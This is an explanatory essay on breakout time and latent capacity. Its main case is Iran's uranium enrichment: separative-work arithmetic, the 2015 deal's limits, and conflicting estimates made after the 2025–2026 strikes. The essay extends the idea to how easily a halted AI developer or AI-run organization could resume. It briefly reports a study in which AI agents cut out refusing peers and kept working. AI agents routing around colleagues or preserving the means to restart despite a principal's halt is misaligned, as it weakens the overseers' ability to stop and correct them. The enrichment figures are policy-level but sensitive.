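# Breakout time and latent capacity: measuring how easily a halted organization could resume

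## What a halt can leave in place

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to do so. Governments estimate it even for states that are not building a bomb, because it measures what a state could do. The same kind of measurement makes sense for any organization that has stopped an activity on command and kept some of the means to resume it, such as a closed power plant, a suspended weapons program or a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models.

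### Two companies and one order

Suppose two companies make the same chemical in identical plants, and both owners halt production on the same Monday. One company dismisses its two hundred workers, sells the machinery for scrap, cancels its supply contracts and gives up its operating license. The other sends its workers home on full pay, has a contractor turn the pumps over, keeps the storage tanks full and gets its suppliers to agree to hold their prices. On Tuesday neither plant makes anything, so an inspector who measured only output could not tell them apart. Yet the idled company could be making the chemical again on Wednesday, while the dismantled one might need two years.

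Both companies have carried out a halt. A halt is an order to stop a course of action and the stopping that follows. The owner is the principal, the person or body entitled to direct the organization and order the halt.

The completeness of a halt is the share of the prohibited activity that has stopped. If a plant made 100 tonnes a day before the order and makes 5 tonnes a day after it, the halt is 95 percent complete. Both companies in the example score 100 percent, but the score depends on what the order covered. An order to stop production does not cover the contractor or the pumps, but if the order added "and all preparation for it", each of the contractor's visits would be a small breach.

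Reversibility is a separate matter of how quickly, cheaply and quietly the organization could resume its old course. The idled company could restart cheaply, but only because it has kept paying wages during the halt. It could also restart quietly, with some telephone calls, whereas somebody would notice the dismantled company advertising for two hundred workers, ordering machinery and applying for a license.

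Resumption time is the easiest part of reversibility to quantify. It is the time from a decision to restart until the organization reaches a stated point on its old course. The answer depends on the point chosen. The idled company might fill its first drum within a day but need two weeks to return to full output, and either figure could truthfully describe how soon it could resume. Disputes over Iran show the problem with leaving the point unstated. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the US director of national intelligence said that Iran would need "years" to rebuild the three main ones. Kelsey Davenport, in the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* (2025), replied that Iran would not have to rebuild all three to get back within quick reach of a weapon, and that it was unclear what officials were measuring the setback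 against.

Latent capacity makes a short resumption time possible. It consists of the people, knowledge, equipment, materials and agreements that would allow an organization to take up a course it does not now pursue. The idled company has kept all of these, while the dismantled company has got rid of nearly all, though its former workers still know how to run such a plant and many presumably still live nearby. Knowledge is the hardest of these assets to get rid of. Davenport likewise argued that no attack could destroy Iran's program outright because Iran could not unlearn what it had learned.

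Evidence that a halted organization could resume is different from evidence that it has resumed. The payroll, the maintenance log and the full tanks show that the idled company could restart, but only output, or something close to it such as power use or deliveries, would show that it had. People who confuse the two may treat the payroll as proof of disobedience, or take zero output on Tuesday as assurance that there will be none on Wednesday. The payroll also doesn't show why the owner is still paying the workers. It may be out of kindness, because a labor contract requires it, or because the owner means to reopen in the spring.

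### Uranium, centrifuges and inspectors

Nuclear arms control has had to distinguish capacity from activity for decades, and much of that work concerns Iran and uranium enrichment. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235 (U-235), which can sustain the chain reaction that powers a reactor or a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238 (U-238), which cannot sustain one by itself. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235.

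The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them using their small difference in weight. They turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge. Oelrich and Barzashka explain in *How a Centrifuge Works* that its main part is a tube that may spin more than 60,000 times a minute. The heavier molecules crowd slightly toward the wall, and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant pipes many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas a little further and passes it on. A plant can switch the same centrifuges from making reactor fuel to making bomb material by changing only the piping between them.

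The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, within the range of 3 to 5 percent that the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) gives for nearly all commercial reactor fuel. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Uranium at either 3.67 or 60 percent is further along the way to weapons grade than its percentage makes it look.

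Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent comes in the early stages, as a count of atoms shows. Of a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. To reach 3.67 percent, a plant has to remove about 800 of the U-238 atoms. Reaching 60 percent takes the removal of about 180 more, and going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about four. The count is a rough guide to the work, because real plants lose some U-235 in the waste and the effort per atom varies, but the overall pattern is right.

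Separative work, counted in separative work units (SWU), is the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. The amount depends on the quantity of uranium and on the concentrations of U-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, but not on the type of machine. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculated that it takes about 202 SWU to make a kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium, a level that weapon designers are said to prefer, from natural uranium. If a plant starts from reactor fuel at 5 percent, 71 percent of that work is already done, and if it starts from uranium at 60 percent, 97 percent is done. The same arithmetic gives about 64 percent for uranium at the deal's cap of 3.67 percent.

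A country that switched off every centrifuge but kept its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would therefore still have the product of nearly all its enrichment work. It might not even need to enrich the uranium further. Holdren notes that 60 percent material can be used in a bomb as it is, though the device would be heavier or the explosion smaller.

Civilian plants raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. By Holdren's figures, enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 146,000 SWU, and enriching the uranium for a simple bomb takes about 10,000. A country with enough centrifuges to fuel one reactor could therefore, in principle, enrich enough uranium for more than a dozen bombs a year, whatever its intentions.

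The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, monitors such plants mainly through safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes these as technical measures for verifying that a state does not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind Iran has, the government declares its nuclear material and related facilities, and the agency checks the declaration through inspections and monitoring. The stated aim is to deter the spread of weapons by detecting misuse early. Safeguards are thus mainly meant to detect misuse or diversion, and a state can own thousands of centrifuges without breaking its agreement. Breakout estimates address how long it would take the state to get from misuse or diversion to a bomb's worth of material.

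### A halt that kept the machines

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran would limit its nuclear program and accept closer IAEA monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. United Nations sanctions returned on September 27, 2025, and the deal is effectively no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

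The deal shows that a single halt can eliminate some assets and leave others intact. Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 3.67 percent, and to sell the excess abroad or dilute it back to the natural level. By January 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile. Iran had also removed and destroyed the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, the other material for bombs. It also removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of the total, but stored them under continuous IAEA monitoring instead of breaking them up.

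The underground plant at Fordow comes closest to the company that sent its workers home on full pay. Iran agreed to do no enrichment there for 15 years, but 1,044 centrifuges stayed in one wing, in six cascades. Two cascades were to spin without uranium, in preparation for making other isotopes, and the other four were to "remain idle" with all their associated infrastructure. The halt in enrichment was complete, but much of a small enrichment plant still stood in the hall with no uranium in it, although inspectors were there to see any restart.

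Iran differs from the two companies in that the principal of the Iranian program was Iran's own leadership. Other governments could negotiate a halt and arrange for inspectors to monitor it, but they had no authority to order one. Breakout time was developed for outsiders like these, who do not control the organization and want to know how much warning they would get. An owner who orders a company to halt starts from a stronger position, with a right to see the payroll and the tanks, but may not use that right or understand what is there.

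Iran also shows how much activity and capacity can differ. In early 2025 US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon", while US officials thought it could produce the material for one in about a week. Since the bombing of June 2025 and further strikes that began in February 2026, more of the uncertainty has been about capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records that American and Iranian officials have both said in 2026 that Iran has not resumed enriching uranium. The IAEA believes that the enriched uranium is still in the country, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, but Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment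 plant, which Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. The best available account is therefore that Iran is not enriching uranium, but nobody outside the country can say with confidence how long it would take to start again.

### Weights, compute and agents

AI developers have counterparts to plant, stock and staff. A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly those units are connected. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model works through an enormous body of examples. A developer can then store the weights as a file and copy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, puts the first stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. These chips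 and the data centers that house them are called compute, and developers need it both to train a model and to run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks of many steps and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that hold different roles, communicate and pursue a common goal, including a consultancy with managers, specialists and interns. An AI-run organization is a working business or institution built on this pattern, in which agents do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions, under a principal who can order them to stop.

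An AI-run organization can fall partly idle while the rest keeps working. Shen and colleagues found that when some agents in the consultancy refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Those agents were declining a task, not obeying an order to halt, but the case shows why the completeness of a halt has to be measured across the whole organization. Reversibility also differs, because an AI developer that ends a training run can keep the half-trained weights on a disk, and an AI-run organization that shuts down its agents has no wages to pay during the halt.

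### The question of completeness

The definition given earlier measures completeness by activity alone, so the company that sent its workers home on full pay has halted as completely as the one that sold its machinery for scrap. Not every principal would be content with that. An owner who stopped production because prices had fallen would be glad to find the staff and the pumps ready. An owner who stopped it because the chemical was poisoning the river might look at the full tanks and the monthly payroll and conclude that the company, though it was producing nothing, had obeyed only the letter of the order. Does the capacity the company preserved make its halt incomplete?

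## Breakout time and how it is calculated

Judging whether preserved capacity matters requires measuring it first. Governments have used breakout time to do this, and a major agreement depended on the result. The core of the calculation is simple division.

### From a decision to one bomb's worth

John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, explained breakout to senators in April 2014. According to the transcript, Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014), breakout starts when Iran's leaders "make a decision to race", abandon the agreed limits and openly enrich uranium, and it ends when they have enough material for one weapon. Kerry added that they would not yet have a warhead, a way to deliver it or the capacity to test one. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* defines the end point as a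 quantity of uranium hexafluoride gas, so breakout time excludes all the work of turning that gas into a weapon.

Breakout time is measured from the decision to break out, so it does not predict when anything will happen. If it is two months today and the plant and the stock stay the same, it will still be two months next year.

Estimators use the plant and stockpile that exist on the day of the decision. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the 2015 deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months. That assumed Iran would use its stock of low-enriched uranium and every centrifuge installed at its two enrichment plants, including the roughly half that were idle. Estimators also usually assume Iran would use the sites it has declared to the IAEA. Sneak-out, the use of secret sites, is a separate case, and Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran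 Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) says production at secret sites alone would take much longer.

The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on who is building it, so most estimators use a fixed amount from the IAEA. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium (20 percent U-235 or more), that amount is 25 kilograms of U-235, which is contained in about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium enriched to 90 percent.

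The IAEA's "significant quantity" includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing and is used mainly to plan inspections, which have to be frequent enough that a state cannot divert that amount between two visits. People often treat it as the least that a bomb could contain, which George Moore (2025) calls a mistake in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. A state that could build a bomb with less than the standard amount would reach its goal sooner than the standard estimate implies.

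### Dividing the work by the capacity

The time a country needs depends on its enrichment capacity and on how much uranium it already holds, at what level of enrichment. In its simplest form the calculation is:

*Breakout time = (separative work still needed ÷ separative work the plant can do in a year) + time to reconfigure the plant*

The plant's yearly work is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each. The time to reconfigure is how long it would take to adapt a plant set up for reactor fuel to produce weapons-grade uranium. Analysts disagree about how long that would be, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), and many published calculations leave it out. Leaving out a week or two makes little difference to an estimate of a year, but it makes an estimate of three days far too short.

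Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, published the main inputs in March 2015, while the deal was still under negotiation. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen put the work of enriching natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium at about 5,000 SWU. Holdren's figure of 202 SWU per kilogram gives a similar total, about 5,450 SWU for 27 kilograms, though at a slightly higher enrichment. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been doing between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. At the top of that range, and starting from natural uranium:

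*5,060 centrifuges × 1 SWU a year = 5,060 SWU a year*

*5,000 SWU ÷ 5,060 SWU a year = 0.99 years, or just under twelve months*

Heinonen did the same calculation for plants of other sizes. Breakout time was six to seven months with 9,000 IR-1s and about nine months with 6,500, the number then in press reports of the talks.

The twelve-month estimate rests on two simplifications that roughly cancel out. It overstates the centrifuges' output and ignores the enriched uranium that Iran was allowed to keep. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculated from production records that an IR-1 averaged about 0.79 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,060 machines do about 4,000 SWU a year and would take fifteen months to do 5,000. But Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. That was about a quarter of the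 feed needed for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. A little under two-thirds of the enrichment work on it was already done, so by a rough estimate it would have cut the total work by a sixth, or 800 SWU. The remaining 4,200 SWU would take between twelve and thirteen months.

The Wisconsin Project also reached twelve months, but with different numbers. It assumed less uranium per bomb, which reduced the work to about 4,000 SWU, and it left out the permitted stock. Combining its 4,000 SWU with Heinonen's 1 SWU per machine gives nine and a half months. "About a year" is a fair summary of the published calculations, though a figure a few months higher or lower is also defensible. It was unclear which inputs the US government had used, and Heinonen, whose own results for the expected terms were under a year, wrote that it was important to find out.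 The government had an advantage over outside analysts because, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association, it tested its assumptions on its own set of IR-1s.

Some experts outside government argued that Iran could cut a few months from the twelve-month breakout time by getting more out of its IR-1 centrifuges, letting its uranium stock grow past the limit or reinstalling centrifuges from storage. The deal partly addressed the last of these. Iran had to remove the pipes and pumps along with the surplus centrifuges, and the IAEA put all of it under seals that would alert the agency to tampering, so reinstalling the machines would take longer. However, *Uranium* notes that Iran had never practiced making weapons-grade uranium, so its leaders could not have been confident of any precise figure.

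### A stockpile as stored work

Enriched uranium keeps the work already put into it, so the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the phrase to explain why negotiators wanted to cap Iran's stock. The idled chemical company would also have stored work if its tanks held half-finished product.

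Published figures for the share of the enrichment work already done agree closely. For uranium at 5 percent, NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) gives 70 percent and Holdren gives 71. At 20 percent, the share is about 90 percent, according to both the Arms Control Association and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At 60 percent, Holdren gives 97 percent and Rob Goldston, in a *Times of Israel* blog post, gives 99. Holdren used a target of 93 percent enrichment and Goldston used 90, which explains a little of the gap. Different assumptions about how much U-235 is left in the waste probably explain the rest.

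The effect on breakout time shows up most clearly when the number of centrifuges stays fixed. The Wisconsin Project calculated these times for IR-1s in late 2015, with no allowance for reconfiguring the plant:

| Centrifuges | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from Iran's stock at about 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 | 12 months | 2.9 months |

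Removing the stock of enriched uranium makes breakout time about four times as long, while cutting the plant from 9,000 centrifuges to 5,060 makes it less than twice as long. The stock has such a large effect here partly because Iran then held enough for about seven bombs. The Wisconsin Project assumed that a country with so much to spare could leave more U-235 in the waste, which uses more feed but takes less enrichment work.

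Starting with more highly enriched uranium shortens breakout time even further. A 2025 analysis by Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, estimated how long one hypothetical plant would take to produce enough uranium for five weapons. It would need 496 days starting from natural uranium, 153 days from uranium enriched to 5 percent, and 15 days from uranium enriched to 60 percent. The shorter times are about 31 and 3 percent of the longest, as expected given how much of the enrichment work was already done.

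Adding to a stock of low-enriched uranium shortens the wait for a first bomb until the stock is large enough to supply one. After that, more uranium at the same level mostly shortens the wait for the second and third. If the stock is too small for one bomb, the plant has to make up the difference from natural uranium, which is slow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute put the amount needed at roughly 1,000 kilograms, far above the deal's cap of 300 kilograms. The cap also applied to uranium in powder form. Otherwise Iran could have met it by turning the gas into powder and later turned the powder back.

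### Two months, a year, less than a week

In late 2013, before an interim agreement took effect, Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to close to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The Arms Control Association puts the breakout time then at two to three months. *Uranium* gives one to two months. Under the agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent and diluted its existing gas at that level or converted it to another form. David Albright, a longtime analyst of Iran's program, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that breakout times would lengthen instead of shortening. Almost all the gain came from the smaller stock of 20 percent gas, because Iran kept its centrifuges, and it was modest because Iran still had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. In April 2014 Kerry put the breakout time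 at about two months, and the usual figure in 2015 was two to three.

The 2015 deal reduced both inputs. According to Defense One, Iran went from 19,000 centrifuges to 5,060 and from 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to 300. The table above suggests that Iran would have needed only about three months to break out with 5,060 IR-1s and its old uranium stock, so the cut in centrifuges alone could not have produced the one-year estimate. US intelligence agencies repeated the estimate of "about one year" in January 2019, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

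Later that year Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent, and the Arms Control Association reported breakout estimates of three to six months. By December the estimate was three to four months. The number of IR-1s in use had risen by only a fifth, to just over 6,100, and Iran was also using several hundred centrifuges of more advanced types. The uranium stock had grown much more, from a quarter of what one bomb needed to more than enough for one.

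After that, higher enrichment shortened the breakout time. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week. By that May, according to the Congressional Research Service, Iran's stockpile included uranium enriched to up to 20 percent and up to 60 percent. In September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Iran would need 12 days, using 40 kilograms of its 60 percent uranium and a small part of its advanced centrifuges. Andrew Bernard reported in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* that the institute thought Iran's breakout capability had grown even though Iran was producing 60 percent uranium more slowly and had diluted some of it. In a July 2024 interview reproduced by Iran Watch, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, put the breakout time at "one or two weeks."

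In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week". *What is the Shelf Life of Intel Reports?*, by the blogger cdrsalamander, quotes the passage, which attributes the short time to a larger and more highly enriched stockpile, expanded enrichment at Fordow, small-scale production of uranium metal and restrictions on IAEA monitoring. Only the stockpile and the added enrichment belong in the calculation. Breakout ends when there is enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, before that uranium is made into metal, and weaker monitoring affects how soon others would notice. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had 408 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the Arms Control Association judged that it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks. After the strikes, the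 inputs to the calculation were uncertain.

Advanced centrifuges had also multiplied Iran's capacity by 2025. Holdren estimates that before the strikes Iran's plants could do at least 60,000 SWU a year, around twelve times what the deal had allowed. At that rate, the 5,000 SWU needed to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium would take about a month. Uranium already at 60 percent needs only about 140 SWU more per bomb, which the deal's 5,060 IR-1s could have done in ten days. Either the added capacity or the stock of 60 percent uranium would have ended the one-year margin on its own, but the stock would have shortened it more.

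With both in place, enrichment would in theory have taken less than a day, so most of the "less than one week" must have been time to reconfigure the plant and handle the material. At that stage, more centrifuges or uranium can hardly shorten the time needed to produce the first bomb's worth of material, so breakout time no longer reflects growth in the program. This may be why the later assessments also included how many bombs' worth Iran could produce in a month.

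State Department officials expected that a return to the deal's limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, even with the surplus uranium gone and the extra machines in storage. Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official cited by the Congressional Research Service, explained that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout.

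### Why the negotiators wanted twelve months

American negotiators of the 2015 deal were instructed to reach a breakout time of one year and maintain it for a decade or more, according to Defense One. They then looked for limits on centrifuges and uranium that would achieve this. The text of the deal does not itself require a one-year breakout time.

They chose one year to give other governments time to respond. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the year reflected how long the parties thought they would need to organize an international response. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, gave the same reasoning, that Iran should not be able to break out "in less time than it would take the international community to intervene". The Congressional Research Service quotes both. Breakout time in this sense sets the response window,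 the time others have to detect a restart and act before it succeeds.

Heinonen worked through how governments might use that time. If Iran made no attempt at concealment, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action, leaving nearly all of the year. If Iran tried to hide its work, the agency would depend on traces of uranium in samples from the site. Results would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. Heinonen concluded that this would leave only three or four months to act, which fits the seven to eight months he had calculated for the terms then under discussion. With a full year, the same delays would leave about eight months.

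Whether even a year is enough depends on the planned response. At the April 2014 hearing, Senator Robert Menendez, who chaired the committee, objected to reports that the talks were aiming for a breakout time of six to twelve months. He said every round of sanctions had needed at least six months before it could be enforced, and longer to enforce in practice, so a short warning would leave a president to choose between a nuclear-armed Iran and war. Kerry answered that sanctions would not decide the matter if Iran broke out openly, and that the United States would probably respond at once. A government prepared to use force might need only weeks of warning, while one relying on new sanctions might wait most of a year for them to take effect.

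A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the twelve-month timeline had helped to structure the negotiations and had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". It gave Congress a single number by which to judge the deal, and critics attacked the deal for achieving "only" twelve months. Brewer thought a somewhat shorter breakout time need not be dangerous, because the deal's monitoring would almost certainly reveal a breakout attempt and Iran was unlikely to make one under those conditions.

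The one-year breakout time was also temporary. After the first decade Iran could begin replacing its IR-1s with better machines, although the 300-kilogram cap would last until year fifteen. Some contributors to *Uranium* expected breakout time in year fifteen to be back at two to three months, and others thought it could fall to a few weeks if Iran perfected its advanced centrifuges.

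## Why estimates for one country run from a week to many years

While inspectors were counting Iran's centrifuges and measuring its uranium, most published estimates of its breakout time were within a few months of each other. Inspectors have had no access to the most important sites since June 2025, and officials have since estimated that Iran is anywhere from a week to "many years" away from a bomb.

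Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. On June 21 the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the complex at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium and kept part of its enriched stock. The two countries attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected the estimates that followed the 2025 strikes. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined an estimate that US envoy Steve Witkoff gave a week before the February 2026 attack. Two months into the new war, Reuters reported the view of US intelligence agencies in a story the Miami Herald published as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

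| Who | When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | June 2025 | "maybe a few months" | Setback to the program |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25, 2025 | "many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 29, 2025 | "a matter of months", or less | Time until a few cascades are enriching uranium |
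| The Pentagon | July 2, 2025 | "one to two years" | Setback to the program |
| Steve Witkoff | February 21, 2026 | "probably a week" | Time to bomb-making material |
| US intelligence agencies (unnamed sources) | May 4, 2026 | Nine months to a year | Time to a finished weapon |

### A week to what?

In an interview reported in *Witkoff warns Iran is 'a week away' from 'bomb-making material'* (Penley, 2026), Witkoff said that Iran was "probably a week away from having industrial grade bomb making material". He presumably meant weapons-grade uranium, since "industrial grade" is not a level of enrichment. His estimate started from Iran's existing stock, and he said of its enrichment, "It's up to 60%."

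Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb takes much less time than producing the bomb itself. US agencies had estimates for both before the first strikes. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that producing the uranium would probably take less than a week, while the intelligence sources in the Miami Herald story recalled an estimate of three to six months for the uranium and the bomb together. Nearly all of that time was for work after enrichment.

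The two end points are easy to confuse. On March 4, 2026, President Trump said that without the new strikes Iran "would have had a nuclear weapon" within two weeks. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, contrasted this with Grossi's statement two days earlier that the IAEA saw no sign of a "structured nuclear weapons program".

Estimates also differ in what they count as a weapon. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, which compares the American and Israeli assessments, both governments thought before June 2025 that Iran could enrich enough uranium quickly. But the Americans added at least three months for a weapon that Iran could deliver, while Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, thought Iran could assemble a crude device in 15 days. A crude device can also use 60 percent enriched uranium without further enrichment,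 and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in Scientific American's *U.S.'s and Israel's war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain* that Iran had enough for several. An estimate that counts such a device as a weapon need not include any time for enrichment.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, drew the opposite conclusion in June 2025 by looking at the steps that follow enrichment. He argued that it hardly mattered where the uranium was, because the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that would turn it from gas into metal, and Iran could not make a weapon without one. But a bomb needs only a small amount of metal, 16 kilograms in the design that Iran Watch uses for its estimates, and Iran had already made 200 grams of uranium metal, enriched to 20 percent, by August 2021. Losing the plant adds some months to the time Iran would need to make a weapon, but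 it doesn't change breakout time, which is counted only until Iran has enough enriched gas for a bomb.

Several of the figures in the table measure a setback, the difference between two resumption times. US intelligence estimated that Iran was three to six months from a weapon before the strikes and nine months to a year from one afterwards, a setback of about six months. That is close to the Defense Intelligence Agency's "few months", an estimate that officials dismissed at the time. A newspaper could fairly have reported the same US intelligence assessment as "up to a year".

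Grossi estimated the time to a much nearer end point, a small-scale restart of enrichment rather than a bomb. He said in the interview quoted by Michigan Public (2025) that Iran could have "a few cascades of centrifuges spinning" within months or sooner. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Sherman that Iran would need years to rebuild its enrichment plants fully, but probably only months to enrich a small amount of uranium to bomb grade and make enough metal for one weapon.

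### What survived, and who can reach it

Witkoff's estimate of a week and Israel's of "many years" also rest on opposite assumptions about whether Iran can get at its nuclear material. Witkoff's estimate requires access to the 60 percent uranium. CSIS notes that the Israeli commission made the lasting effect of the strikes conditional on Iran not getting access to nuclear material.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where all the uranium is. Satellites photographed trucks at Fordow on June 19, 2025, two days before the American strike. An analyst at the imaging company Maxar thought some were carrying dirt to seal the tunnel entrances. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Fortune (2025) that Iran could plausibly have driven the uranium away, because the canisters, unlike centrifuges, are fairly easy to transport. The IAEA believes that about half of the 60 percent stock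 was in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post wrote that Iran had no access to its material. By mid-year the newspaper had learned that Iran now had ways to reach it, and that Israeli officials feared it would end up where they could not track it.

Accounts also conflict on the condition of the centrifuges. Officials quoted in the first days said they were largely intact, but Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that any had survived at the three sites. Israel later concluded that a fraction of the roughly 20,000 Iran had been running survived, but that they were buried under rubble where Iran could not use them. Iran may have others in storage. It has not let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production since early 2021, and Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had made 10 percent more advanced machines than it installed, it would have more than 1,300 spare. The 10 percent is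 only an illustration, and no inspector has seen such a store.

CSIS worked out what these unknowns do to breakout time:

- If Iran has its whole stock and thousands of hidden centrifuges, it needs about six weeks to install nine cascades of its IR-6 model and then five to ten days to enrich one bomb's worth. CSIS gives a range of one to three months.
- If the strikes destroyed or buried the 20 and 60 percent uranium, Iran has to start from reactor-grade material. It might spend six months to a year rebuilding its capacity, ten to twelve weeks installing cascades and one or two months enriching. CSIS gives at least six to twelve months, though the steps add up to between nine and seventeen if Iran takes them one after another.

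Witkoff's week probably came from the enrichment step in the short scenario, which takes about a week once the cascades are in place. Nine cascades of 174 machines hold 1,566 centrifuges, and Iran Watch's figures for a plant of that size, with a mix of models, work out at about six days per bomb. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute also traced the week to the few days that Iran's old plants would have needed, but added that, to his knowledge, Iran was not running any centrifuges. Brendan Green, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Cincinnati, told Sherman that a week was reasonable only "IF the preconditions of having the uranium and the centrifuges are met". In February 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran met the second condition, so the claim was wrong, or at best unsupported, as a description of Iran at that time, although the arithmetic was sound.

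The estimates also differ over where Iran would do the work. Bombing has made sneak-out more likely than open use of the declared plants. According to CSIS, American analysts seemed to expect Iran to repair its old sites, while Israeli analysts reportedly expected it to abandon them for new ones. A secret site could be small. Iran Watch estimated that 1,044 centrifuges would fit in the space of two and a half basketball courts. Starting from 60 percent enriched uranium, they could enrich enough for five bombs in 45 days, but starting from natural uranium they would need more than four years. Iran Watch calls these times theoretical minimums, and they leave out building the site and installing the machines. It also reasons that the risk of discovery grows each day a secret plant runs, so the 60 percent stock makes a small one practical.

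Some estimates give the minimum time, while others give the likely time. CSIS lists factors that technical estimates of the minimum struggle to include, such as paranoia, bureaucratic friction, trouble buying parts and the loss of scientists whom Israel killed, all of which would make the real time longer. Kimball's "months" was a judgment of the likely time, while Witkoff's week was a best case for Iran that assumed the difficult parts were already done.

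Estimates differ even on how many bombs Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium could make. The IAEA says it would make about ten after further enrichment. Witkoff said eleven, as reported in Penley (2026), *Witkoff warns there was 'almost no stopping' Iran from enriching uranium*. Iran Watch got twelve from a slightly smaller stock because it assumed that each bomb needs less uranium.

### Two months of war and the same estimate

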